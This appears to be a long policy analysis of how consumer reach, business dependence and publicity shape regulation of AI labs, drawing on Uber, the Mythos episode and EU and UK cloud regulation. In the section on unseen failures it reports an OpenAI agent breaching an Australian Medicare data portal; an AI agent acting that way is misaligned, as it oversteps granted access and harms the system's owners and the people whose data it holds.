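In Denmark, by contrast, taxi companies raised the possibility that Uber was cheap because its drivers evaded tax. Unions joined in because taxes pay for the Danish welfare state. The largest union, 3F, commissioned comic videos in which "Poul Uberman" praises the service until his colleagues, or his mother-in-law in a nursing home, point out the damage to public services. The videos drew more than 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. Uber withdrew from Denmark in 2017.

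The Danish unions got people to think about Uber from a taxpayer's point of view, without having to deny that it was convenient. Culpepper and Thelen expect platform power to fail whenever users start thinking as citizens in this way, or when an event sets a company's interests against those of its users, as the Cambridge Analytica scandal did at Facebook.

Harm to outsiders does not necessarily have either effect. Amazon's fast, cheap delivery depends on harsh working conditions, and because shoppers benefit, they have a reason not to look too closely. People who use a cheap chatbot might be just as reluctant to find out whom it harms.

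Platform power has less influence on independent regulators than on elected politicians. In India, Facebook spent $45 million promoting Free Basics, a free package of limited internet services, and urged people to write to the telecommunications regulator in support. The regulator complained that Facebook was turning a consultation into an "orchestrated opinion poll" and ruled against the company in February 2016. Culpepper and Thelen therefore expect courts and competition authorities, rather than angry consumers, to provide any lasting check on these companies. They acknowledge that platform power is too recent to test systematically, so their evidence is a set of cases.

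### Have ChatGPT's users defended OpenAI?

ChatGPT looks like a good candidate for platform power. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44% of 5,119 adults surveyed by Pew Research Center said they used ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier, while only 6% said they used Claude. If consumers do protect AI labs, OpenAI has a good deal of protection to lose and Anthropic has little.

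No frontier lab, including OpenAI, is known to have used its chatbot to rally users against a rule, however, the way Uber used its app. The nearest equivalent is a ballot initiative on companion chatbots that OpenAI proposed in California in late 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as a new way of making AI policy, by appealing directly to voters. But OpenAI was asking voters to adopt a rule it had written, and it hoped to reassure parents worried about children's safety. In March 2026, EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, joined child safety advocates in asking OpenAI to withdraw the initiative, partly because it would limit families' ability to sue.

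Users have organized a little on their own, both against AI regulation and against an AI company. A petition titled *Stop SB 243 & EU AI Act* asked legislators to amend or abolish two laws that, its organizers complained, were forcing companies to retire emotionally expressive chatbots. It showed about 20 recent signatures. A better-known campaign, QuitGPT, urged people to leave ChatGPT after OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon. Euronews (2026) reported that it recommended Claude and Gemini among the alternatives. In both cases users acted as citizens, much as the Danish unions hoped Uber's riders would.

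The industry has mostly tried to win elections with money. Leading the Future, a political committee whose funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had raised over $100 million by June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). It told voters about AI's economic benefits, not that they could lose access to their chatbots. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that committees funded by the AI and cryptocurrency industries had backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races to produce a result. If AI companies were confident that their users would defend them, they would probably have appealed to those users first.

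Still, platform power can work without a campaign, and few AI rules have tested it yet. A rule that makes a lab publish its safety tests doesn't stop anyone from using ChatGPT to plan a holiday. Italy came closer to a test in March 2023, when its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there for about a month. The service returned after OpenAI gave users more information and more control over their data. An independent regulator made that decision, as Culpepper and Thelen's theory would predict. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so few people depended on it yet.

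### Does using AI make people approve of it?

Platform power requires people to like a service as well as use it. In 2018, according to Culpepper and Thelen, 56% of Americans thought technology companies should restrict false information online even at some cost to free expression, and only 39% thought the government should. That suggested the public was more comfortable with the companies than with regulators. AI labs are not trusted in the same way. Gottfried and colleagues found that about six in ten Americans lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Distrust of government may protect the labs somewhat, but much less than public affection would.

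Americans are using AI chatbots more while growing more negative about AI. The share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, although Pew changed the wording of its question in between. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys based on random samples and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

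National trends could hide a group of devoted users. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, is more useful because it groups respondents by how often they had used AI in the past month.

| AI use in the past month | Expect a positive effect on the US | Expect a negative effect | Think government has regulated AI too little |
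|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 9% | 54% | 71% |
| Once to a few times | 14% | 40% | 70% |
| Many times or almost every day | 29% | 29% | 63% |

Frequent users view AI much more favorably than non-users do, but most of them still want more regulation. The eight-point gap between the two groups' support for regulation could be chance, because the margin of error on the difference is about nine points for groups of this size. The survey results also don't show that using AI improves people's opinion of it, because people who already like AI probably use it more. Differences by age are evidence against such an effect. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots, at 66%, and also the most likely to expect AI to harm society, at 48%, according to Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026).

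Other surveys suggest the same. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reported that 48% of daily users and 50% of all adults were worried about AI, though its online sample was not random. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a seven-country survey, found that people who trusted technology firms were not significantly less likely to support regulating AI.

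The best evidence that the public is becoming more favorable to AI comes from Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). In early October, 46% viewed AI favorably and 45% unfavorably, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Such a quick change suggests that opinion is not settled. But even a more favorable public might not oppose new rules. In another Navigator Research survey, 60% wanted more regulation, including a majority of those who viewed AI favorably.

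Polls like these ask about regulation in general, and someone who wants "more regulation" can still be furious when a particular rule takes away a feature they use every day. Consumers could therefore still shield AI labs, but there is little sign that they do. A lab that loses its consumers probably loses less protection than Uber would.

### When banks, hospitals and ministries depend on a lab

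Selling to organizations can give a lab a different kind of protection. Structural power can come from more than the fear of losing investment. More recent research, as Culpepper and Thelen summarize it, describes how governments and businesses depend on each other, in ways that vary between firms and over time. A company can also gain structural power by providing a service that other institutions need to function, as AT&T did when the American government relied on its telephone network.

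Suppose a regulator finds a serious flaw in one lab's model and wants the lab to withdraw it for 30 days. If the model only powers a consumer chatbot, its users are annoyed and many switch to a rival's app. If banks use it to detect fraud, hospitals to write up patient notes and a ministry to process benefit claims, the withdrawal interrupts all this work at once. The regulator will hear from bank executives and probably from another minister. A quick patch and a promise to do better will start to look reasonable, and the public may never learn that anyone discussed a withdrawal.

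How much structural power protects an individual lab depends on how easily its customers can switch, and Spellbook's move toward OpenAI shows that some can. If banks can change models in a week, a regulator can suspend one lab without much disruption. Suspending every lab's most capable models at once would be far more disruptive, because customers would have no comparable model to switch to. Structural power may therefore protect the industry from a general restriction better than it protects one lab from an order that targets it alone.

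Dependence can also lead to more regulation, as it did for electricity companies. Customers who can't do without a supplier want rules on prices and reliable service, and a bank that relies on a model would probably welcome a rule requiring the lab to give notice before changing it. Structural power mainly protects a company from rules that would interrupt its service, but these include many of the rules that matter most for safety, such as orders to withdraw a model or delay a new one.

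Nobody has measured the structural power of AI labs, so this remains a prediction, but the labs already appeal to national dependence. In March 2025 OpenAI cited competition from China as a reason to exempt it from state AI laws (Meyer, 2025, *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*).

### The three effects together

The table compares three simplified companies. The entries are judgments based on the evidence above, and "lost" means lost relative to a company that sells only to the public.

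| Company | Spotlight lost | Consumer shield lost | Structural power gained | Likely effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot firm | None | None, though the shield looks thin | Little, until employers come to rely on it | Scandals lead to rules, unless the rules threaten the app itself |
| API firm | Much, unless a failure makes the news | Nearly all | Large if customers can't switch quickly, small if they can | Weaker where switching is slow |
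| Defense supplier | Most, since secrecy hides the work | All | Large within the ministry that uses it | Weaker from outside, possibly stricter from the buyer |

The result for the API firm depends on how much its consumers would have protected it. If they would have fought for it as Uber's riders did, losing them could leave it more exposed, even with less publicity. The polling suggests they would not. If so, the firm escapes some attention and loses little protection. How easily customers can switch then matters most, because a firm they can replace in a week has lost its consumers without gaining much structural power.

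Consumer anger and a minister's worries about disrupted services both weigh more on elected politicians than on an independent regulator. Such a regulator could restrict any of the three companies if it had its own technical staff and a legislature had already given it the power.

OpenAI doesn't fit any single row because it is gaining structural power while keeping its consumers. It still attracts public attention, but a rule that interrupted its service would anger both its users and its business customers.

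## Where public attention to AI labs comes from

One premise of the argument is that a lab with fewer consumers gets less public attention. Anthropic and OpenAI allow a rough test, because both sell general-purpose models to businesses but OpenAI has far more consumers. In figures published by MediaPost, Emarketer forecasts that 36.6% of US internet users will use ChatGPT in 2026 and 5.4% will use Claude. That is nearly seven ChatGPT users for every Claude user, close to the ratio in Pew's February survey. If attention were proportional to the number of consumers, OpenAI would get about seven times as much as Anthropic.

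### News coverage and name recognition

The gap in news coverage was almost as wide in 2025. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* reports that, across 12,000 articles from 500 leading outlets in 37 markets, OpenAI accounted for 22% of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic for 4%, a ratio of 5.5.

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, did not fit the pattern. It appeared in 19% of the coverage, compared with 11% for Gemini, in a year when it faced bans and geopolitical suspicion. Yet only 31% of American adults had heard of DeepSeek by June 2026, compared with 83% for Gemini, according to Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable because Carma counted articles worldwide, but journalists can evidently write a lot about a company that most Americans haven't heard of.

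The gap in news coverage between OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude narrowed sharply in early 2026, at least in Australia. Medianet, a media-monitoring company, counted Australian coverage in *I switched from ChatGPT to Claude. The data tells me exactly why* (2026). For most of 2025, about 2,500 online news articles a month mentioned ChatGPT and about 700 mentioned Claude. In February 2026 the figures were 2,820 and 2,236, and in March and April Claude's count was more than 80% of ChatGPT's.

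Most of the rise probably came from two events: Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisement mocking the ads in ChatGPT, and its later dispute with the Pentagon, which labeled the company a supply-chain risk. About one in six stories about Claude mentioned the Pentagon. The count is crude, because its author had recently switched to Claude and "Claude" is also a first name. But the first name was just as common in 2025, so it cannot explain why the number of articles tripled.

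The new attention then brought Anthropic consumers, the reverse of what the argument describes. Claude rose from 41st to 7th in Apple's App Store within days of the advertisement, and reached first after the Pentagon dispute. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours, and that a Reddit post urging people to cancel ChatGPT got 30,000 upvotes. Companies with many users may therefore tend to be well known partly because publicity brings in users.

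Surveys also show a smaller gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in name recognition than in user numbers. Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026), in *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, asked 2,187 registered voters in March which companies they had heard of. Some 74% had heard of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic and 54% of Nvidia, which is known for the chips that power AI. Only 1.8% claimed to know Moros, an invented company included to catch careless answers.

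People know less about the labs' leaders. In April, 31% of adults were not familiar with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive (Verasight, *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is*, 2026). The figure for Anthropic's Dario Amodei was 50% (Verasight, *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is*, 2026).

| What is compared | OpenAI | Anthropic | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast share of US internet users, 2026 | 36.6% | 5.4% | 6.8 | MediaPost |
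| Share of news coverage of AI companies, 2025 | 22% | 4% | 5.5 | Carma |
| Australian online articles about the chatbot, February 2026 | 2,820 | 2,236 | 1.3 | Medianet |
| Voters who had heard of the company, March 2026 | 74% | 47% | 1.6 | Alvarez and colleagues |
| Adults familiar with the chief executive, April 2026 | 69% | 50% | 1.4 | Verasight |
| Adults who had heard of the chatbot, June 2026 | 90% | 51% | 1.8 | Verasight |

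The last three rows measure only whether people have heard of a company, so they probably understate how much more attention OpenAI gets. The people who know Anthropic are also not representative of voters. Alvarez and colleagues found that voters with a postgraduate degree were 26 points more likely to have heard of it than those with a high school education or less, and Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans. Still, Anthropic is prominent for a company that earns nearly four-fifths of its revenue from usage fees. Axios (2026) reported in May that it ranked 15th for reputation in the Axios Harris Poll, which covers the 100 most visible brands.

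The *AI Company Communications Study 2026* (2026), from the trade publication Everything-PR, suggests the opposite. It reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed OpenAI's by April 2026, at about $30 billion against $25 billion, while OpenAI still received several times as much press coverage. The study gives no article count, so Medianet's figures are better evidence, although they cover only one country.

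Some of the attention Anthropic gets may be a by-product of ChatGPT. Gottfried and colleagues reported that when Pew asked people what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. No kind of workplace software was named often enough to make the list. The share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026. If people form their idea of AI from chatbots and then worry about AI companies in general, one lab can leave the consumer market and still get public attention, but this would no longer hold if most labs left.

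### A model the public could not buy

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a product that drew government attention without having any consumer users. According to *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's announcement of 7 April 2026, the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found thousands of serious ones. These included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic offered the model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, and said it had no plans for a general release.

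The federal government reacted the same day. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large American banks to the Treasury and warned them about the new risk of cyberattacks. They did not announce the meeting, which Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) made public. On 10 April the Bank of Canada discussed the same risks with Canada's major lenders. A week later Amodei was at the White House, which wanted the government to have wider access to the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

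President Trump's administration had spent its first year removing its predecessor's AI safety measures, but Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that the administration was now considering a formal government review of new models before release. The Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

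The proposals then shrank. The White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an order on 21 May, then canceled the signing about three hours beforehand, when some were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) traces the cancellation to a call that morning from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks reportedly told the president that voluntary review could harden into licensing and slow American companies down. The draft order already stated that it created no mandatory licensing. The order that Trump signed on 2 June kept the review voluntary and cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30.

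The toughest measure came ten days later, on 12 June, when the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company took both offline and complained that the directive did not specify the security concerns (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). This last episode is a less clean test, because Anthropic had released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, to the general public the same week as the order.

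The April events show that a dangerous model can put a lab on the government's agenda even if the lab has no consumers. Mythos alarmed officials, though it came from a lab with far fewer users than OpenAI. OpenAI soon had a model with similar hacking ability, which also went first to selected organizations. Officials reacted to the first model with this ability, and they would probably have done the same if it had come from a company with no consumers.

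They did need to know about it, however. Anthropic told officials what the model could do, then announced it publicly with examples. It had commercial reasons to publicize a powerful product, and had long presented itself as the cautious lab. If a company had discovered the same ability and quietly sold it to a few customers, there would have been no announcement to prompt an urgent meeting that day. Mythos is therefore good evidence only about labs that disclose dangerous capabilities.

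The alarm did not spread far among the public either. Two weeks after the bank meeting, half of American adults still did not know who Amodei was. In March, 47% of registered voters had heard of Anthropic, and in June, 51% of adults had heard of Claude. The two surveys covered different groups and different names, but they show no sign of a jump in awareness. The attention came from finance officials, bankers, security specialists and the press, who could follow the subject without much interest from voters.

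A private call from a well-connected insider stopped a public signing, which resembled the quiet politics that Culpepper describes. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* points out that the April meeting at the Treasury produced no rules, written record or public statement. The meeting may still have created obligations, though mainly for the banks, because directors who ignore a warning from the Treasury Secretary could face lawsuits if hackers later get in. So the government's first response put more legal pressure on the possible victims than on the company that built the model.

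### Data centers, jobs, children and executives

Many Americans have an opinion about data centers being built near their towns, while most will never have one about software flaws in an operating system. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* reports that US electricity prices rose 6.9% in 2025 and that data centers accounted for roughly 40% of the growth in electricity demand. Abigail Spanberger won the 2025 election for governor of Virginia partly by linking high utility bills to data centers. Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier describe opposition from both progressives and Trump supporters in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026). By 3 November 2026, voters could decide on data centers directly in local ballots.

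A lab can attract this kind of attention without selling to consumers. Heavy use by businesses also takes computing power, so a lab can cause more construction while selling less to the public. But residents direct their anger at whoever owns the site or sends the electricity bill, which is often a cloud or power company. The remedies they ask for include higher taxes on data centers, which New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, promised, and refusals of planning permission, which towns can issue. These might raise a lab's costs or delay its next model, but they don't require anyone to test the model.

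Concern about jobs should grow as labs sell more to businesses, since employers are the ones who replace staff. Anthropic surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that job loss was the most common fear in every state, held by 64% of people overall (Anthropic, 2026). Dependence on AI for thinking came next, at 56%, though that fear has more to do with people's own use of chatbots. Amodei has added to the worry about jobs by warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

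It is harder to say how much of this attention reaches the labs. People who lose a job or have an insurance claim refused may never learn whether a model was involved or which lab made it. Concern about jobs can therefore make AI a larger political issue without drawing much attention to any particular lab.

Of the sources of public attention to AI labs, harm to children depends most on consumer use. Parents can see which app their child is using, and they can take the transcript to a reporter or a legislator. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (2026), Leicht names child safety as the most promising subject for opponents of state AI laws who want a federal bill, because Republicans would rally behind it and Democrats would find it hard to refuse. The same bill can include other AI provisions. If the labs stopped serving the public, legislators would lose a cause that makes it easier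 to pass rules on less emotional subjects.

Company leaders attract attention for reasons that often have little to do with how many people use their AI. In Carma's study, Altman received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders in 2025, Musk 27%, Nvidia's Jensen Huang 13% and Amodei 4%. Altman's share is probably due to ChatGPT, but xAI doesn't explain Musk's, since only 15% of the voters in Alvarez and colleagues' survey had heard of the company. Huang got three times as much coverage as Amodei although Nvidia has no popular chatbot.

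This kind of fame can split public opinion by party, as happened after FTX collapsed. Axios reported that Republicans rated OpenAI's reputation one point higher than Democrats did in 2024, and that the gap had grown to twelve points by 2026.

### When no customer sees the failure

Complaints from chatbot users alert others to problems, but no user is watching when an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, works inside or against an organization's computer systems. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government was not told until September.

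OpenAI has more consumers than any other lab discussed here, except perhaps Google, but they did not bring this incident to light any sooner. People who use ChatGPT cannot see what a separate agent does to a government website. Whatever else a lab sells, an agent's failure becomes known only when the lab, the owner of the damaged system or an investigator finds and reports it.

A lab's consumers may matter more once news of an incident is out. Most readers already know the maker of ChatGPT, but an editor would have to explain who an obscure supplier was before readers could be angry with it. A story that appears three months late has less effect, though, because engineers may already have fixed the fault and officials have less reason to act quickly. For agents, a legal duty to report incidents promptly would therefore probably draw more public attention than a larger number of consumers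 would.

Anthropic chose when to announce Mythos, supplied the evidence and had briefed officials in advance. In the Medicare case, by contrast, the government learned only months later what had happened to one of its own systems. A lab has more reason to announce that its model is powerful than that its agent broke into something, so the public is likely to hear about capabilities sooner than about failures.

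### Widely disliked, rarely a priority

Other polls also show that Americans are uneasy about AI. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in early March, 26% had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one (Fortune, 2026). Of the subjects in the poll, only the Democratic Party and Iran scored worse. About two-thirds of adults in Pew's February survey thought AI was advancing too quickly (The Next Web, 2026). In a May 2025 survey cited by Sanders and Schneier, more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy.

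These answers show how concerned voters are about AI, but not how important they consider it relative to other issues. Leicht acknowledges that advances in computing place low when pollsters ask voters to rank issues. Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that AI would be "background music" in the 2026 campaign, making voters more anxious about the economy without dominating the debate. A politician who reads both kinds of poll would conclude that voting for AI regulation is politically safe and that ignoring it is fairly safe.

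Leicht thinks the rankings are misleading because, when AI starts to affect people's lives, they may call the problem unemployment, inequality or the power of technology companies, all of which poll as important issues. This is plausible, and it would explain how AI can matter in an election where hardly anyone names it. But the claim is hard to disprove, since almost any economic complaint could count as a complaint about AI.

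How a public concern is labeled affects oversight. Voters angry about electricity bills give legislators a reason to change electricity prices, and voters afraid of unemployment give them a reason to spend more on benefits or retraining. Neither group is asking for inspections of frontier models, so attention to AI could rise for years while only specialists followed the labs' own conduct.

The industry's political spending has also drawn some attention. By GZERO Media's count, Leading the Future, the committee that Brockman helps to fund, had raised $125 million to oppose candidates who favor regulation, and the whole industry had put about $150 million into the midterms. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who co-wrote an AI regulation bill and then ran for Congress. The committee spent more than $1 million on negative advertising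 against him. The ads let Bores pose as the victim of a few AI oligarchs, in Daponte-Smith's description, and he made that case on national television.

That publicity came from the industry's own spending, and Bores could have had it even if nobody used ChatGPT. It is unclear whether it changed votes. Early in the year Leicht expected Bores to lose a crowded primary regardless, and warned that both sides would read too much into races decided by other factors. The same caution applies to the first competitive races, where the industry's committees mostly backed losers, because voters had many reasons to prefer the other candidate.

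Leicht expects the best chance for a federal AI law to come just after the new Congress takes office in January 2027, before presidential candidates begin campaigning on the subject late that year. Leicht advises people who care about frontier safety to build their aims into bills on subjects voters already care about, because negotiators could drop a separate safety bill as soon as it got in the way. A child-safety law, for example, could require labs to test whether their models deceive or flatter users, as well as check users' ages. Parents worried about chatbots would push for the law, and if the test applied to the underlying model, it would also cover the version that a bank or a ministry buys.

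## Cloud computing: a business service that regulators reached late

Cloud companies rent out processing power, storage and software over the internet, mostly to organizations, and charge by use. Frontier labs sell API access in much the same way, often through the same companies. Banks and ministries already depend on cloud companies, though the people they serve rarely think about these suppliers. Cloud computing is therefore the closest commercial parallel to a lab that doesn't sell to consumers, and it has a twenty-year record.

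Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006 through Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Microsoft followed in 2010 with Azure. Amazon did not publish AWS's revenue until April 2015, when it reported about $4.6 billion for 2014.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, later spent 22 months examining the market. Its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and that spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020. AWS and Microsoft each had 30–40% of the market for basic computing infrastructure, and Google had 5–10%. Fewer than 1% of customers switch provider in a year. A customer who leaves may have to pay "egress fees" to move its data out, and may have to rewrite software built around one provider's features.

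The CMA calculated that customers would overpay by about £500 million a year if prices were 5% above the competitive level. That is roughly £7 a year for each UK resident, included in the prices of things like groceries and train tickets. Few people would write to a legislator about such a small amount, especially when it doesn't appear on a bill.

### The same companies under the same law

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses need to reach their customers. The European Commission named the first ones in September 2023. It designated Amazon for its marketplace and advertising service, and Microsoft for Windows and LinkedIn, but left out both companies' cloud services, as IBTimes UK noted in *EU Launches DMA Investigation into US Hyperscalers over Market Power* (2025).

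The comparison is unusually close because the companies, the regulator and the law were all the same. The Digital Markets Act lists cloud computing among the services it covers, but the way it measures size left a gap. The Commission presumes a company is a gatekeeper if it is worth at least €75 billion or has large enough EU sales, and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

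Amazon's store sells to individual consumers, so it easily meets a threshold based on user numbers. The Digital Services Act, a companion law on online content, also sets a threshold of 45 million users, or 10% of the EU's population. Amazon's store falls under that law too, and the company lost a challenge to the store's designation in November 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Amazon’s action against the Commission's decision designating the platform Amazon Store* (2025).

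A cloud company might sell to an airline with 20 million passengers, none of whom has an account with the cloud company. The EU has a little over 30 million businesses, so if each customer counted once, a cloud company could sell to all of them and still fall below the threshold.

The Commission can also investigate a service that falls below the numerical thresholds and still name its owner a gatekeeper. It did this quickly for a consumer product, Apple's tablet software iPadOS, opening an investigation when it named the first gatekeepers and adding iPadOS to the list less than eight months later, in April 2024. It did not open its cloud investigations until 18 November 2025. On 8 December 2026 it named Amazon a gatekeeper for AWS and Microsoft for Azure, according to its announcement, *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*.

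The cloud services therefore came under the Act 39 months after the same companies' consumer services, and the Commission didn't open a case for the first 26 of those months. The delay may be due to low visibility, or tablets may have been easier to assess because the Commission had just analyzed Apple's phone software and knew much less about how companies buy computing power. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

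User numbers played little part in the European Commission's reasons for acting. *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), from June, points to high switching costs, the companies' long lead over competitors and the growing importance of AI tools to cloud buyers. The December decision adds that many businesses in travel, healthcare, finance and retail use the two clouds to serve consumers. A gatekeeper must legally stand between businesses and end users, and these business customers provide the link to end users.

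The companies have six months to comply, so the duties will apply from June 2027 unless a court intervenes. Foo (2026) reports in *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules* that Amazon plans to sue and that Microsoft objects that the Commission ignored Google Cloud's growing power. It is also unclear how well the duties fit cloud computing. For example, a ban on ranking your own products first matters a great deal in an online shop but very little in a data center. In November 2025, the Commission opened a third investigation into whether the existing duties work for cloud services.

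### Britain settles for voluntary changes

The UK started earlier but has done less. Ofcom, the communications regulator, studied the cloud market for 12 months and referred it to the CMA in October 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *The CMA anti-trust investigation into AWS and Microsoft explained*. In July 2025 the CMA's inquiry group concluded that competition was not working well. It recommended that the CMA's board prioritise investigating whether AWS and Microsoft have "strategic market status", the British counterpart of gatekeeper status. That designation would allow the CMA to impose binding requirements.

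In March 2026, the board decided against that for now and relied instead on changes that the two companies had offered (CMA, *Actions on cloud and business software*, 2026). Both will waive egress fees for at least 180 days when a UK customer switches, up from 60 days at Microsoft and 90 at Amazon. They will also connect their data centers directly to each other and to Google's. Both promised to write the new fee terms into UK contracts, so customers could enforce them but the CMA could not. The CMA can still open a formal case.

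Smaller cloud companies were unimpressed. Mark Boost, who runs the British provider Civo, said that voluntary arrangements "will not provide real impact", as quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*. The law firm Macfarlanes asked in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026) whether the CMA was under-using its new powers. The inquiry's chair had quit over its "slow pace", according to a headline in The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*.

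There are signs of quiet politics here. Some smaller providers complained that the largest have unfair access to politicians and senior civil servants, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* (2026). The government had also told the CMA to use its powers in ways that support economic growth. But a competitor's complaint is weak evidence of influence, and the CMA took some care over conflicts of interest. Its chair, Doug Gurr, who once ran Amazon's UK business, took no part in the decision.

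By March 2026 the CMA had used strategic market status three times, for Google's search engine and for Apple's and Google's mobile platforms. All are consumer services, so the UK, like the EU, seems to have started there. However, the CMA was considering voluntary commitments for the mobile platforms, so it wasn't reserving this gentler approach for business suppliers. Its board next opened an investigation of Microsoft's business software because it saw no real progress on licensing. Microsoft charges AWS and Google much more for some of that software than it charges customers of its own cloud.

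The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), published on 16 October, proposes giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software. The CMA must decide by 13 February 2027. EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) reports that the designation would cover five digital activities and could lead to rules on cloud licensing. Almost every office worker knows Windows and Office, although they are sold to organizations, but few people know Azure.

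The CMA concluded in October that cloud companies could do more, and in November it sent a questionnaire about two tools that developers use, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). Four years after Ofcom began its study, the CMA had imposed no binding requirement on any cloud company.

### Who raised the alarm

Much of the pressure on regulators came from competitors. Slack, which makes a workplace messaging app, complained to the Commission in 2020 that Microsoft was bundling its rival product, Teams. In 2022 CISPE, a trade group of European cloud providers, complained that Microsoft charged customers more to run its software on other companies' clouds, according to ITPro's *Microsoft to face UK competition probe over business software practices* (2026). Google made a similar complaint in 2024. Campaigners also pressed regulators. In *Levelling the playing field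 for cloud services*, the Open Markets Institute, which opposes concentrated corporate power, called on the Commission to investigate Google Cloud as well.

Competitors know the technical details and can pay lawyers, so they are effective whistleblowers in an industry the public ignores. But they can also settle or withdraw their complaints. CISPE reached an agreement with Microsoft that other industry groups criticized, and Google withdrew its complaint once the Commission had opened its own investigations.

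Two outages in October 2025 drew public attention to the cloud. On 20 October, a fault at AWS disrupted Signal, Epic Games and many other services for about 15 hours. Nine days later, a failure at Azure kept air passengers from checking in and interrupted votes in the Scottish Parliament. *EU to soon classify AWS and Azure as gatekeepers under DSA*, a short news report, describes these outages as the trigger for the EU investigations, which began less than three weeks after the Azure failure.

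The outages may have affected the timing, but they can't explain much else. The Commission began with three investigations and a joint team with the Dutch competition authority, which had published its own study of the cloud market in 2022. The Commission's stated reasons for its December decision were market position and dependence, not reliability. Politics is another possible explanation, because politicians were worried about foreign suppliers and the cloud companies were American. The Commission announced the investigations on the day EU leaders met in Berlin to discuss digital sovereignty, meaning Europe's ability to run its own technology. In the UK, the CMA also noted growing interest among MPs from several parties in the country's dependence on a few cloud companies.

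Financial regulators had started much earlier. In September 2020 the Commission proposed the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025 and lets European financial supervisors oversee technology companies that banks and insurers depend on. In November 2025 they named 19 such suppliers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The supervisors can demand documents, inspect premises, recommend changes and fine suppliers that refuse to cooperate. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the list. The law considers how much banks depend on a supplier, regardless of how many consumers use it.

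A 2023 British law allows the Treasury to designate critical suppliers to the financial sector, and detailed rules took effect in January 2025. When AWS had an outage that October, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. The House of Commons Treasury Committee promptly asked why Amazon was not on the list. As in the argument about AI labs, public attention led legislators to question why officials had not used a power they already had.

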